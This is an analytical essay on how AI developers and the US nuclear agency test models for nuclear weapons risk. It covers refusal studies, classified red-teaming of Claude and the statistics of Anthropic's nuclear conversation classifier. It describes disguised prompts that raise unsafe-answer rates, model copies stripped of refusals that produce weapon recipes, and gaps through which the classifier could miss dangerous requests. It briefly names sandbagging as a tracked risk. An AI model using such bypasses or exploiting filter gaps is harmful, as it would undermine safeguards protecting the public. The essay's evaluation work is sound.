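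An outsider cannot tell how to interpret the four lowered ratings. The first experts may have been too easily impressed and the later ones corrected them, or the first experts may have noticed something real. A second opinion is useful when both experts can look up the answer, but this evaluation could not use the official answer.

In 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangers it tests for before releasing a model. It kept biological and chemical risk among its tracked categories but moved nuclear and radiological risk to a lower tier of "research categories". In their comparison of developers' frameworks, Gupta and colleagues mark OpenAI's coverage of CBRN weapons as "downgraded".

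Recent system cards are consistent with this change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) separately assesses the model's capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also gives updates on two research categories, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). No heading in its contents list mentions nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers the company's most capable broadly released model and rates its cybersecurity abilities as critical. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that the model's biological and chemical risk was rated high. One test in the card measures how well Astra resists attempts to get round its refusals, using a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity.

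OpenAI could still be testing for nuclear risk in private or with the government, since a missing heading does not prove that it has stopped. But the o1 results should not reassure anyone about Astra, because they were limited when OpenAI published them and they concern a much weaker model.

### Studies that measure refusal

Researchers outside the large developers have mostly tested whether models refuse. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, put 200 prompts to ten commercial models, including 50 prompts on nuclear weapons. They gave each model one plain and two disguised versions of every prompt, for a total of 1,500 answers on nuclear topics. Two raters labelled every answer safe or unsafe, and disagreements went to arbitration.

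The median rate of unsafe answers was 55.1% for nuclear prompts, the lowest of the four areas, and 71.3% for chemical prompts. Claude Opus 4 gave unsafe answers to as few as 2% of prompts in one version, and a small Mistral model to as many as 96%. Across all four areas, the median rose from 33.8% for plain requests to 86.0% for requests using the more effective disguise.

These figures are useful for comparing refusals. If two companies both forbid a type of request and one company's model complies far more often, that model's refusal training is probably worse. But the paper also describes the unsafe answers as harmful CBRN content, which its method cannot support. The raters sorted answers into eight types, three unsafe and five safe. None of the types covered answers that were on topic but wrong. Such an answer would normally count as unsafe, even if following it would ruin the user's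 project. An answer that only repeated the content of the prompt also counted as unsafe.

The raters could also have counted dangerous answers as safe. They rated an answer as safe if the model turned a harmful request into a related harmless one, for example by discussing legitimate research in the field. That is reasonable for most subjects, but in nuclear weapons work, a detail that looks harmless to an uncleared rater could be one that the government protects. The true share of dangerous answers could therefore be higher or lower than 55%, and the raters' close agreement does not help determine which.

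There are other reasons for caution. Employees of Enkrypt AI, a company, wrote the paper, and several entries in its reference list look wrong. The models date from the second quarter of 2025. The full set of prompts was withheld, so other researchers cannot have nuclear experts regrade the answers.

*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Swiss team behind Apertus, a family of fully open models, tried to see what its models would produce if they didn't refuse. The team tested release candidates alongside copies altered to remove refusals, which is sensible for an open model because anyone who downloads it can alter it the same way. The altered copies produced realistic-looking recipes for weapons. In the cases examined, the testers found that no recipe was sufficient for assembling a weapon at home or added anything to what was already on the web.

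But the team assumed a moderately sophisticated attacker building a weapon at home, and left out nuclear weapons because the components are hard to get, assemble and package for delivery. It left out biological weapons as well. Xu and colleagues accept that such tests are important for the most advanced models, but consider them a lesser concern for a medium-sized one. That seems fair for a model with 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. However, a summary table in the same report marks the whole category of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks as "evaluated", so a reader who looked only at the table could easily believe that someone had checked the nuclear part. Spiez Lab, part of the Swiss government's civil protection office, did have early access to the models to evaluate this category.

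### How much more developers publish on biology

Of the ten earlier human studies from 2023 to 2026 that Gupta and colleagues list, nine were wholly or mainly about biology and none focused on nuclear weapons. The exception to the focus on biology was a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts, which mixed all four CBRN areas and found no significant uplift.

The biology studies are also becoming more realistic. In one, 57 novices worked on computer-based biology tasks, and those with AI help were about four times as accurate as those without it. In another, 153 novices did practical work in a real laboratory, under a plan registered in advance. AI help made no significant difference to the main outcome, though it gave a modest benefit at some intermediate steps. Practical trials largely avoid the grading problem, because researchers can see whether a procedure works without relying on experts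 to judge the instructions. Outside nuclear researchers have no equivalent test. Even Livermore used a hypothetical test and calculated the result from secret knowledge.

Developers' own reports, including Anthropic's September 2026 card, have the same imbalance. The CBRN section of *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* covers four automated benchmarks, at least three of which test laboratory biology. They include a set of 108 questions in which the model must find and fix an error in a laboratory procedure, and a difficult virology troubleshooting test. Because the questions have known answers, Amazon can report that the model scored 0.29 on the virology test, compared with 0.30 for an earlier model. The assessment of biological and chemical capabilities takes up about eleven pages of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card.

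Secrecy only partly explains why developers publish less about nuclear risks than biological ones. They have good reasons to worry more about biology, and would probably publish more on it even if no nuclear information were secret. But the lack of published nuclear results should not count as evidence that the nuclear risk is low, because a developer could publish nothing whether it had tested thoroughly and found no problem or had never tested at all.

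Amazon's trial shows that some nuclear results can be published in detail. Experts rated the model's instruction as at least as good as an expert teacher's in 26% of the nuclear plans, well above the study's 10% threshold for concern. The study still found no material uplift, because the plans were not much better than those written with a search engine. An outsider who had graded only the quality of the model's explanations would have been much more worried.

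### Theft and sabotage instead of weapon design

The Frontier Model Forum avoided the secrecy problem by studying theft and sabotage at civilian nuclear sites instead. It funded a project on this with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports that the project held two virtual meetings between AI companies and nuclear security experts, in July and October 2025, and consulted other experts separately. The Forum refers to both virtual and in-person workshops.

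Lackner and Kara give a better reason for the choice than convenience. They think a non-state group could possibly build a crude device from public information, so keeping the group away from nuclear material matters more than keeping it away from design advice. The Nth Country Experiment supports their view of how much information is available, though its participants were much better qualified than most terrorists. Lackner and Kara also argue that the AI community has paid less attention to nuclear weapons than to biological or chemical ones, perhaps because people assume they can't make progress without classified information.

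The experts divided an attack on a nuclear site into choosing a target, planning the attack, and carrying it out. They expected AI to help mostly with the first two. Public licence applications, environmental studies and court records contain more detail about nuclear sites than most people can digest. A model could read all of it, compare sites with similar designs, and perhaps fill in some of what officials had blacked out. Some participants doubted that this was new, because older software can also sift large amounts of data.

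Outsiders can do more in this area than in weapon design. Amazon's smuggling study is one example, and the Forum wants to develop shared tests that use no sensitive or classified information. But outsiders still cannot grade some answers. If a model infers the layout of a guarded building or guesses the missing words in a document, only the site's operator or regulator can confirm that it is right, and they have strong reasons not to. A test without sensitive information could measure how well a model gathers and organises public facts, but probably not whether its conclusions about a real site are correct.

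Lackner and Kara do not expect AI developers to prevent the misuse of models against nuclear sites. The sites vary too much, and too much about them is secret, for any filter to block every such misuse, and users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. They conclude that the people who protect the sites will have to do most of the work and should assume that attackers have AI help.

This advice is useful to a plant operator, but it doesn't answer the physicist's question. Better guards and fences don't stop a government or group that already has nuclear material. The Forum's project did not cover weapon design or the production of material. Checking a chatbot's answers on those subjects requires comparing them with classified information, which in the United States only the government or people it has cleared can do.

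## How the government tests models in secret, and what a result can show

The NNSA has been comparing Claude's answers with classified knowledge since April 2024. Its staff can grade the answers, which the physicist can't do. The outline of their procedure is public, but the questions, the model's answers and the results are secret.

### The procedure

Typing a classified question into the public version of Claude would send a secret to a private company, so testers need a copy of the model in a classified environment. Anthropic put one in a Top Secret cloud environment where NNSA staff could question it, according to the WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (Gault, 2025). Axios reported that Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use.

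This copy differs from the product that the public uses. Anthropic runs its account monitoring on its own systems, so tests in a sealed cloud probably measure the model more than the safeguards around it. What a result shows also depends on which version of the model the testers had. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes testing both ordinary versions, trained to refuse harmful requests, and "helpful-only" versions without that training. When an ordinary version reveals nothing, its training to refuse may be hiding an ability to answer. A wrong answer from a helpful-only version probably means that it lacks the ability. In its descriptions of the partnership, Anthropic doesn't specify which kind the NNSA used.

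NNSA staff then attack the model, looking for ways someone could use it to develop a weapon. They also test for radiological risks, which involve spreading radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Anthropic says this red teaming went on for a year before any work on the classifier began. The company did not say how many testers or conversations were involved, or whether the model could search the web or use other software.

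These details can change the result, because a capable model can look harmless if testers make little effort to draw out its abilities. In its own biology tests, Anthropic gave the models specialised tools and rewrote its prompts after studying their failures. It also counted the scores of every version it tested, including those it never released. The NNSA may have been as thorough, but outsiders cannot tell.

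Before findings go back to the company, officials have to decide which parts are classified. A transcript in which Claude correctly answers a question about weapon design would contain Restricted Data. The question might be classified too, if it showed which problems the government considers important. Even a list of the questions Claude got right would confirm that its answers were accurate, and the "no comment" policy exists to prevent such confirmation.

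After this review, the NNSA "shares only high-level metrics and guidance" with Anthropic, the company wrote in the May 2025 card. Anthropic does not publish the results.

Anthropic therefore knows only part of what happens in the tests of its own models. If the NNSA told it, for example, that 3% of conversations had raised a serious concern, Anthropic's engineers would know that something was wrong, but not which answers were to blame or whether those answers would save a weapon builder a day or a year. Guidance from the NNSA could point them towards a subject area. The NNSA later provided more detailed guidance in the form of risk indicators for the classifier.

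The secrecy also weakens the company's internal checks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one team wrote a report on the model's dangerous abilities and another team criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, then made the decision. The second team could question how colleagues had run a biology test, but it could not question the NNSA's grading in the same way because it had only high-level metrics.

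### Which models, and when

Anthropic says its formal partnership with the NNSA began in February 2024, two months before the tests started. The two sides probably needed that time to get the model into the secure environment. In the pilot, the NNSA first tested Claude 3 Sonnet, and by November 2024 it had moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had already released that model in June, so any findings about it came too late to affect the release decision.

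The tests continued after the pilot ended in February 2025. Gault reported that the NNSA had red-teamed successive Claude models, and Anthropic confirmed in August 2025, without naming the models, that the evaluations were still going on. It is unclear whether they continued after President Trump's order against the company in February 2026.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the most recent model that either side has clearly identified as having been tested. Even a very thorough test of it would show little about Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released more than two years later.

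### What Anthropic has published since

The May 2025 card covers nuclear and radiological risk in one paragraph, which says that Anthropic runs no tests of its own for nuclear risk, relies on the NNSA, and uses the results to develop safeguards. Anthropic also relied on outside analysis of chemical weapons risk, from the UK and US government AI institutes.

The biology results in the same card are much more informative. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had decided beforehand that the risk would be acceptable if the model raised scores to no more than 2.8 times the level without it. Readers can see how close the model came to that limit and object that the groups were small.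 Anthropic thought the result was too close to the limit to rule out serious risk, and released the model with stronger protections.

The nuclear results also matter to the release decision. At the time, Anthropic sorted its protections into numbered AI Safety Levels. A model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, for example by designing novel weapons, would have required the fourth level. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 was far below this threshold, and the detailed evidence it published for this conclusion came from biology. The NNSA's results may also have supported the conclusion, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

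Anthropic corrected the card in July and September 2025 but listed no changes to the nuclear passage. In February 2026, the Claude Opus 4.6 card still had a heading that covered nuclear risks, but the tests summarised under it were all in biology.

That same month, Anthropic left nuclear weapons off its list of priority risks. Its *Risk Report* (2026) assesses four dangers: sabotage by AI models, automated research, the production of known chemical or biological weapons, and the production of novel ones. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in April, lists the same four. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a third party's online summary, lists the threats that Anthropic assessed for its Claude Mythos Preview model, and nuclear weapons are not among them. The three threat models in the company's August 2026 risk report do not include nuclear weapons either.

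The policy mentions "weapons development" once, as a field in which automated research could threaten international security. But for now Anthropic plans to test for that danger only in AI research, partly because it finds AI research easier to assess.

Anthropic could defend leaving nuclear weapons out. It gives priority to threats that combine great damage with high likelihood, that AI clearly makes worse, and that look plausible given history. Nuclear weapons easily meet the standard for damage, but the difficulty of getting nuclear material lowers the likelihood and limits how much difference AI could make. The President's order cannot have caused the change, because the rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026, three days before the order.

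Leaving nuclear weapons out of the risk reports limits outside checking, because those are the documents that Anthropic aims to have outsiders review. But including them might not help much, because secret NNSA findings would fall under two of the policy's rules. The policy forbids reviewers to disclose matters of national security, and it lets Anthropic remove from their copy anything that the law prohibits it from sharing.

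### The 2024 order and the other developers

The tests of Claude began as a pilot with one company. On 24 October 2024, President Biden ordered a larger effort in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25. He gave the DOE 120 days to "seek to develop" the ability to test AI models rapidly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. The department was to work mainly through the NNSA and coordinate closely with the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and the National Security Agency.

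The memorandum called for facilities that could run both classified and unclassified tests, using Restricted Data and secret information about threats where necessary. The DOE also had to create and update automated evaluations, build an interface for human red teamers, and arrange the technical and legal means to move models into the facilities quickly and securely. The models would include the government's own, companies' proprietary models and open-weight models.

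This would have fixed some weaknesses of the pilot. The NNSA could have rerun an automated evaluation on each new model to see whether the risk was growing, whereas the results of red teaming depend on who does it and how hard they try. The government could also have tested open-weight models without waiting for a developer to volunteer. For the physicist, the unclassified tests would have been most useful, because the government could have published at least some of them.

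The deadline fell on 21 February 2025, a month after Biden left office, and it is not publicly clear whether the department met it. The order is no longer in force, because President Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the old memorandum "outdated" and says it burdened AI adoption and left the government dependent on single vendors.

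The tests may have continued after the 2024 order ended. The NNSA had started testing Claude six months before Biden signed the memorandum, so it evidently did not need a presidential order. But without an order, the agency can stop testing whenever it chooses, and outsiders might not find out for a long time.

CAISI's role is mostly to sign the agreements that give the government access to models. A model that a company submits for general testing could also reach nuclear specialists through CAISI's TRAINS taskforce.

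Anthropic appears to be the only developer with a publicly confirmed programme of NNSA red teaming, though the agency could have tested other companies' models without announcing it. OpenAI agreed to government testing in August 2024, but four months later its o1 system card still described a nuclear evaluation with the DOE as a future step, which suggests that the agreement had not yet produced one. The 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow classified testing, but they do not show that testers asked the models about nuclear weapons.

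Recent government testing that the public can see has focused on dangers other than nuclear weapons. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. (CAISSI appears to be a new name for CAISI.) Under the June 2026 order on cyber capabilities, if a model reaches the secret threshold, the government asks its developer for access up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists. No equivalent threshold or waiting period for nuclear risk is publicly known.

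The rules for testing can be secret as well as the results. In August 2026 the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### What it means if the testers find nothing

Outsiders do not know whether the NNSA found anything serious in Claude. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, disputes how much anyone could learn about the model's safety from a test that found nothing serious.

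Khlaaf argues, in remarks summarised by the AI Now Institute, that a language model is only as good as its training data. If Anthropic never trained Claude on nuclear secrets, the model had little to reveal, however well or badly the NNSA questioned it. In Gault's article, she concludes that finding nothing does not show that the testers' prompts were comprehensive. She also considers the classifier that followed moot, and calls Anthropic's promise security theatre.

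Her argument is a stronger criticism of the test than of the model. If Claude lacked the knowledge, it was safe in that respect, and the NNSA was right to find nothing. But it would be a mistake to reuse the same prompts on a later model and trust them because earlier tests had found nothing, since they would never have been tried on a model that had the knowledge.

The NNSA could answer this objection by running its prompts on a model it knew had dangerous knowledge and counting how often the testers found that knowledge. Scientists call this a positive control. Anthropic's descriptions of the partnership do not mention one, though the agency could have run one without telling the company.

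Khlaaf's argument also affects what the NNSA could learn from Claude about misuse. When a model gives dangerous answers, its testers learn which kinds of conversation lead to them. If Claude gave none, the agency had to base its risk indicators mainly on what its staff already knew about weapons. They know a great deal, which limits the problem, but a year of red teaming may have contributed less to the indicators than Anthropic's account suggests.

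Anthropic replied to Gault that much of its safety work is meant to have safeguards ready before the risks arrive. This is a good reason to build a safeguard early, because if the company waited for proof that a model could help build a bomb, some users might already have had that help. But the reply does not address Khlaaf's point about evidence. A developer that builds a safeguard before the dangerous ability exists cannot yet test the safeguard against that ability, so it has to keep testing as the models improve.

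A better reply to Khlaaf is that a model does not need secret documents in its training data if it can work out the secrets from public ones, as the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment did. Claude 3 Sonnet could not have done the same, so Khlaaf was probably right about the first models the NNSA tested.

Khlaaf is less likely to be right about current models. She also said in 2025 that language models fail at basic mathematics, but in 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Weapon design depends on experimental data and practical experience as well as mathematics, but these proofs make it much harder to assume that a model can only repeat what someone has already written down.

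This makes the absence of secrets from the training data less reassuring and Khlaaf's criticism of the early tests more important. If models have gained the ability to combine public sources since 2024, a clean result from 2024 does not show whether the same prompts would expose that ability.

### How far a clean result should move an outsider

Suppose the NNSA announces that it has tested a new model and found no serious concern. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can help the physicist judge how much this should reassure her. All the numbers in this calculation are invented.

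Before the announcement, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the model could give serious help to a weapon builder. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would be dangerous and 800 would not. A strong test would catch 90% of the dangerous ones and raise a false alarm on 5% of the others, so it would clear 20 dangerous models and 760 harmless ones. After a clean result, her estimate should therefore fall from 20% to 20 in 780, or about 2.6%.

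The same calculation as a formula, with D for "dangerous" and C for "she hears that the result was clean", is:

P(D | C) = P(C | D) × P(D) ÷ [P(C | D) × P(D) + P(C | not D) × P(not D)]

= 0.10 × 0.20 ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.80) = 0.026

If the test were weak and caught only 30% of dangerous models, it would clear 140 of the 200, and her estimate would fall only to 15.6%. She does not know which kind of test the NNSA ran. If she considers both kinds equally likely, she should expect the test to catch 60% of dangerous models, and her estimate falls to 9.5%.

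She also has to consider how the agency would report a bad result. If it stayed silent whenever it found a problem, a clean announcement would be as strong evidence as the clean result itself, because only a clean result could lead to one. The announcement is weaker evidence if a bad result could be reported as a good one. For example, officials might remove the worrying details as classified and leave a bland summary. Suppose she gives even odds that a serious finding would reach the public as "no serious concern found". Half of the 120 dangerous models that the test caught would then be added to the 80 that it missed, and half of the 40 false alarms to the 760 harmless models that passed. She would hear good news about 920 models, 140 of them dangerous, so her estimate would fall only to 15.2%.

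| What she assumes | Chance of hearing good news if the model is dangerous | Chance of hearing good news if it is not | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong test, honest announcement | 10% | 95% | 2.6% |
| Weak test, honest announcement | 70% | 95% | 15.6% |
| Unknown test, honest announcement | 40% | 95% | 9.5% |
| Unknown test, and even odds that bad news would sound like good news | 70% | 97.5% | 15.2% |

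The last row is closest to her real position, and in that case the announcement hardly changes her mind, though it is still evidence she should consider. Someone who heard "tested by the government's own nuclear experts" and assumed the first row applied would be far too confident.

Her final estimate also depends on her starting one. If Khlaaf had persuaded her that the model almost certainly lacked the knowledge, she might start at 2%. With an unknown test and an honest announcement, she would end at about 0.9%, but most of her reassurance would come from what she already believed about the training data.

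In reality she has heard no announcement, because Anthropic does not publish the results. If the company withholds them whatever the NNSA finds, its silence is equally likely for a dangerous model and a harmless one, so her estimate stays at 20%. But suppose a company always announced clean results and withheld bad ones. With the unknown test from the table, it would be silent about 120 dangerous models and only 40 harmless ones, so its silence should raise her estimate to 75%.

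To get from 15.2% to 2.6%, she would need to know how often the test catches a model that has the dangerous ability, and whether a bad result would be reported to her accurately. Neither fact would reveal how to build a weapon, although the government might worry that publishing the detection rate would show an adversary how good its tests are.

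## How the nuclear classifier was built and what its accuracy figures show

Anthropic does not publish how often the NNSA's secret tests detect a dangerous model, but it has published a detection rate for the classifier that followed them. With some arithmetic, the physicist can use that rate to estimate what the company did not spell out, including how many of the test questions were harmful, how many of those the classifier missed, and how much chance may have affected the result.

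### From a list of warning signs to a filter

Gault reports that after a year of red teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic its list of risk indicators, which is controlled but not classified. The list is meant to separate conversations about developing weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

A list of indicators that people without clearance can read can't name secret technical details without revealing them. The NNSA could leave those details out, but the classifier might then miss questions about them. It could instead describe the surrounding topics more broadly, which would make the classifier flag more innocent conversations. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has publicly explained how they dealt with this.

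Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen, but the company has not published how they did it. Developers often give a language model such a list and ask it to judge each conversation. They can also have a language model write many examples of each item and train a smaller model on those examples.

Developers can build a nuclear filter without the NNSA. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a classifier that anyone can download, along with the list of harms it is based on. One line of the list covers designing nuclear or radiological weapons, and others cover malware, fraud and self-harm. A classifier built from one such line depends on what its underlying model already associates with nuclear weapons. The NNSA's list presumably adds the judgment of people who know which subjects matter.

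To test its classifier, Anthropic needed conversations whose correct labels it already knew. It did not want to show users' conversations to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), and the NNSA could not share everything it knew about weapons. Anthropic considered these restrictions harder to deal with than the engineering. To work around them, it used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic prompts, some concerning and some benign.

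Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which confirmed that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. The company used the agency's comments to refine the classifier and repeated the cycle. By the announcement in August 2025, the classifier was monitoring part of Claude's traffic.

The table shows what each party knows about these steps. Some entries for the NNSA and Anthropic are inferences, because the two have not published everything they told each other.

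| Step | What the NNSA knows | What Anthropic knows | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing risk indicators | The list and the secrets behind it | The list | That the list exists, and its purpose |
| Building the classifier | Unclear | The full design | That it labels conversations in real time |
| Writing test prompts | Its own examples and the results it received | The examples and every prompt | That the prompts were synthetic, and roughly how many there were |
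| Checking labels | Its judgments and all the reasons for them | The judgments, but probably not any classified reasons | That the NNSA confirmed the match |
| Refining the classifier | Its own comments | The comments and the results for every version | One set of percentages |
| Monitoring traffic | Probably no users' conversations | The share of traffic, the flags and what came of them | That the share is limited, and a few examples |

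People with classified knowledge judged the classifier's work only when the NNSA checked the labels. That check would have been strongest if the agency's experts had labelled each prompt before seeing any other label, because people tend to agree with a plausible answer they have already seen. Anthropic's account does not make clear whether they did.

### What the percentages imply

Besides the 94.8% detection rate with no false positives, Anthropic reported that the classifier labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The company did not publish the counts, but the percentages nearly determine them. Since the classifier mislabelled no benign prompts, every error was a concerning prompt that it missed. These misses made up 3.8% of all the prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones, so the share of prompts that were concerning was:

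(1 − 0.962) ÷ (1 − 0.948) = 0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 73%

FedScoop reported that the test used more than 300 prompts. If it had used exactly 300, about 219 would have been concerning and 81 benign, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the concerning ones.

The counts must be whole numbers, which narrows the possible test size a little further. Eleven misses would fit both percentages only in a test of 286 to 293 prompts, which is fewer than FedScoop reported. Twelve misses would fit a test of 312 to 319 prompts, about 230 of them concerning. Twelve is probably the correct number, though 13 misses in about 340 prompts would also fit. The differences are too small to change the conclusions, so 300 prompts is close enough for further calculations.

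All of this assumes that the three percentages come from the same test, that Anthropic rounded them in the usual way, and that FedScoop's number refers to that test. If the 300 prompts were instead spread over several rounds of refinement, the final test was smaller and its results are less certain.

Anthropic's announcement gave only the overall accuracy, rounded to 96%. This is the least informative of the three figures because it depends on the mix of concerning and benign prompts. A classifier that flagged everything would have scored 73% on this test. If one conversation in 10,000 were concerning, a classifier that flagged nothing would score 99.99%.

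The figures are also easy to misread. Axios first reported that the 5.2% were benign conversations labelled harmful, then corrected this to harmful conversations labelled benign. The correction matters because a missed harmful conversation would benefit a weapon builder, whereas a false alarm might annoy a student.

### How certain the figures are

Even a well-designed test of 300 prompts can only estimate the classifier's detection rate. If the 219 concerning prompts were a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones, catching 208 of them would be consistent with a true detection rate of roughly 91% to 97%, at the 95% confidence level.

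The classifier flagged none of the 81 benign prompts, but by the usual 95% confidence standard, this test cannot rule out a false positive rate as high as about 3.6%, or one benign nuclear conversation in 28. A classifier with that rate would still have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of the 81 prompts (0.964^81 ≈ 0.05).

The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the prompts were not a random sample. Anthropic generated them from the NNSA's examples, and prompts that come from the same example are likely to resemble each other. Suppose there were only 20 concerning examples (the real number is not public) and the classifier got either all the variations on an example right or all of them wrong. The 219 prompts would then give the physicist no more information than 20 would. Missing one example out of 20 would also give a detection rate of about 95%, but the true rate could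 be from about 76% to 99%. The variations were probably less alike than that, so the right range probably lies between this one and the narrower one.

If Anthropic used the same prompts in every round of refinement, the final score partly measures how well its engineers corrected mistakes they had already seen. Developers normally avoid this by setting some prompts aside until the end. Anthropic has not said whether it did this or wrote new prompts for the last round. Axios reported that the company used the synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier, whereas Anthropic describes them only as a way to validate it. If the same prompts served both purposes, the 94.8% figure is probably too high.

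Classifiers usually give each conversation a score and flag those that score above a threshold set by the developer. A lower threshold than the one Anthropic chose might have caught some of the prompts this classifier missed, while also raising some false alarms. Anthropic published the result for only one threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how much detection it gave up to avoid false alarms.

### Why rare conversations cause false alarms

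Almost three quarters of the test prompts were concerning. In real traffic the share is tiny, and this changes how much a flag means.

If one conversation in 10,000 were concerning, a million conversations would include 100 concerning ones, and the classifier would catch about 95 of them. If it also flagged 0.1% of the 999,900 benign conversations, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 95 of roughly 1,095 flags, or about 9%, would be correct.

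| False positive rate | False alarms per million conversations | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | about 36,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% |

All three rates are compatible with a test in which 81 benign prompts caused no false alarms. To show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate was below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts without a false alarm, and about 30,000 for 0.01%. Secrecy does not explain why the test used so few benign prompts, because prompts about coursework, medicine or power stations are easy to write and need no classified information.

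The calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because it treats all benign conversations alike. Most people ask Claude about things like recipes or computer code, and a nuclear classifier should almost never flag them. Suppose only 1,000 of the million conversations touch on nuclear subjects, 100 of these are concerning, and the classifier makes no mistakes on the rest of the traffic. A false positive rate of 3.6% among the 900 benign nuclear conversations would then produce only 32 false alarms, and about three quarters of the flags would be right.

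On the other hand, the true share of concerning conversations may be far lower than one in 10,000. If it were one in a million, a false positive rate of 0.1% across all traffic would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every correct flag. The physicist cannot tell which scenario is right, because Anthropic has said publicly only that nuclear conversations are rare.

The harm from a false alarm depends on whether the flag leads only to a review or blocks the reply. A review takes some computing or staff time and slightly reduces the user's privacy, while a block could keep an engineering student from getting an answer. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) reported that the classifier could block concerning conversations, and gave building nuclear reactors as an example. Anthropic's own account describes identifying and monitoring such conversations but does not mention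 blocking them. The risk indicators also should not flag questions about reactors.

### What happened on real traffic

Once it was running, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East that had brought nuclear weapons into the news. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a step it calls hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The added context made it clear that people were only discussing the news.

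A second step like this can greatly increase the share of flags that are correct. Take the example with 95 correct flags and 1,000 false alarms, and suppose the review dismisses 95% of the false alarms but also wrongly dismisses 5% of the correct flags. About 90 correct flags and 50 false alarms would remain, so 64% of the remaining flags would be correct, up from 9%, but the overall detection rate would fall from 94.8% to about 90%. These review rates are invented, since Anthropic has not published the real ones.

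As evidence that the classifier caught genuine problems, Anthropic reported that it correctly flagged prompts from the company's own red teamers, who were running routine tests with deliberately concerning prompts and did not know the classifier was on. This is better evidence than a planned demonstration because the testers could not have chosen prompts to suit the classifier. But Anthropic did not report how many prompts there were or whether the classifier missed any, and it gave no example of a real user with harmful intentions. Prompts written to be concerning may also be easier to spot than questions from someone trying to pass as a student.

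Anthropic concluded that the classifier "still performed well" on traffic that was more complex than the test prompts, but gave no figures. It could measure the share of false alarms fairly easily by reviewing a sample of flagged conversations, but measuring misses would be much harder. In the example, about five concerning conversations in every million go unflagged, so reviewers sampling unflagged conversations at random would have to read around 190,000 to find one, and they might not recognise it. The NNSA's experts probably would recognise it, but Anthropic has a duty to protect its users' conversations from outsiders, including the government. Synthetic tests are therefore likely to remain the main evidence of how much the classifier catches.

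Anthropic's biology safeguards show how much a filter can change after release. When these safeguards were triggered in Claude Fable 5, the system switched the user to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced an update to reduce false positives, which cut these switches by about 85% in the company's testing. If the removed switches were mistakes, then most switches before the update were unnecessary, including some for people asking about symptoms or lab results. Nothing comparable is public about the nuclear classifier, so the physicist cannot tell whether it had a similar problem.

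### Coverage

A larger test could settle most of these doubts, but not whether the NNSA's list is complete. The share of truly dangerous requests that the classifier catches also depends on coverage, the share of those requests that the risk indicators describe. If the classifier catches nothing outside the list, then:

true detection rate = coverage × measured detection rate

If the list had 80% coverage, the true rate would be about 76% (0.80 × 0.948). With 50% coverage, it would be about 47%. Anthropic would have reported 94.8% in either case, since the test probably shares the list's gaps.

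The assumption that the classifier catches nothing outside the list is pessimistic. A dangerous request outside the list may still resemble one on it, or the user may mention a bomb. The test does not show what share of these requests the classifier catches, but if it caught half, 80% coverage would give a true rate of about 86%.

Coverage also limits what better engineering can achieve. At 80% coverage, a perfect classifier would raise the true rate only from 76% to 80%. Increasing coverage to 90% with the existing classifier would raise the true rate to 85%. Anthropic's engineers can work on the detection rate, but only people with classified knowledge can tell how much coverage could increase.

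To measure coverage, such people would have to write a set of dangerous requests without looking at the list, then count how many the list describes. The NNSA may have done this, but it has not published a result. It might be reluctant to, because an adversary who saw a figure of 80% would learn that the list missed a fifth of the dangerous requests, though not which ones.

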